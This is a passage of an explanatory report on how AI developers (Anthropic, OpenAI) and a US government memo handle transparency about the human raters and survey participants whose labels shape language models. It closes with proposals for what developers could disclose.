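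Anthropic says it works with labelling platforms whose workers select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It requires the platforms to commit to fair pay and safe working conditions. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 index, gave the company no points for disclosure of raters' instructions, pay or location, but credited it with publishing significant information on worker protections. Anthropic's early research described its instructions to raters, but the assessors couldn't tell whether the company still used them.

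The company's statement has hardly changed since. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's training and testing, has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, quotes nearly the same wording from that section. The statement covers how platforms should treat raters, but not the raters' politics or how consistent their labels are.

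OpenAI has published much more about its public survey. According to OpenAI, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. The company used their rankings and explanations to propose changes to its Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It says future surveys should give people more context and time to deliberate. This was a research project, so it provides little information about the raters who supply OpenAI's ordinary training labels.

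OpenAI used language models to remove participant-written criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, or that ignored the instructions, such as "I like this". The models also removed criteria they classed as excessively subjective. This makes the dataset easier to use, but in a project about people's values it could also remove sincere views that are hard to turn into a rule.

The US government has focused more on what models produce than on who trained them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies' contracts for language models to address truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and risks, and for a way users can report biased answers. They may also ask about post-training,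 any development work outside the United States, and the results of political bias tests, but the memo doesn't mention raters.

Testing outputs makes sense for a buyer, because a biased rater pool matters to users only if it affects the answers. But this testing can't show whether a lean came from raters, written instructions or pre-training, so a developer can't use it to decide what to fix. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, also criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

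Developers could disclose much more about their raters without revealing any individual labels. For each kind of task, a developer could publish how it recruited its raters, their political balance, their golden-question scores, and how often they agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels.
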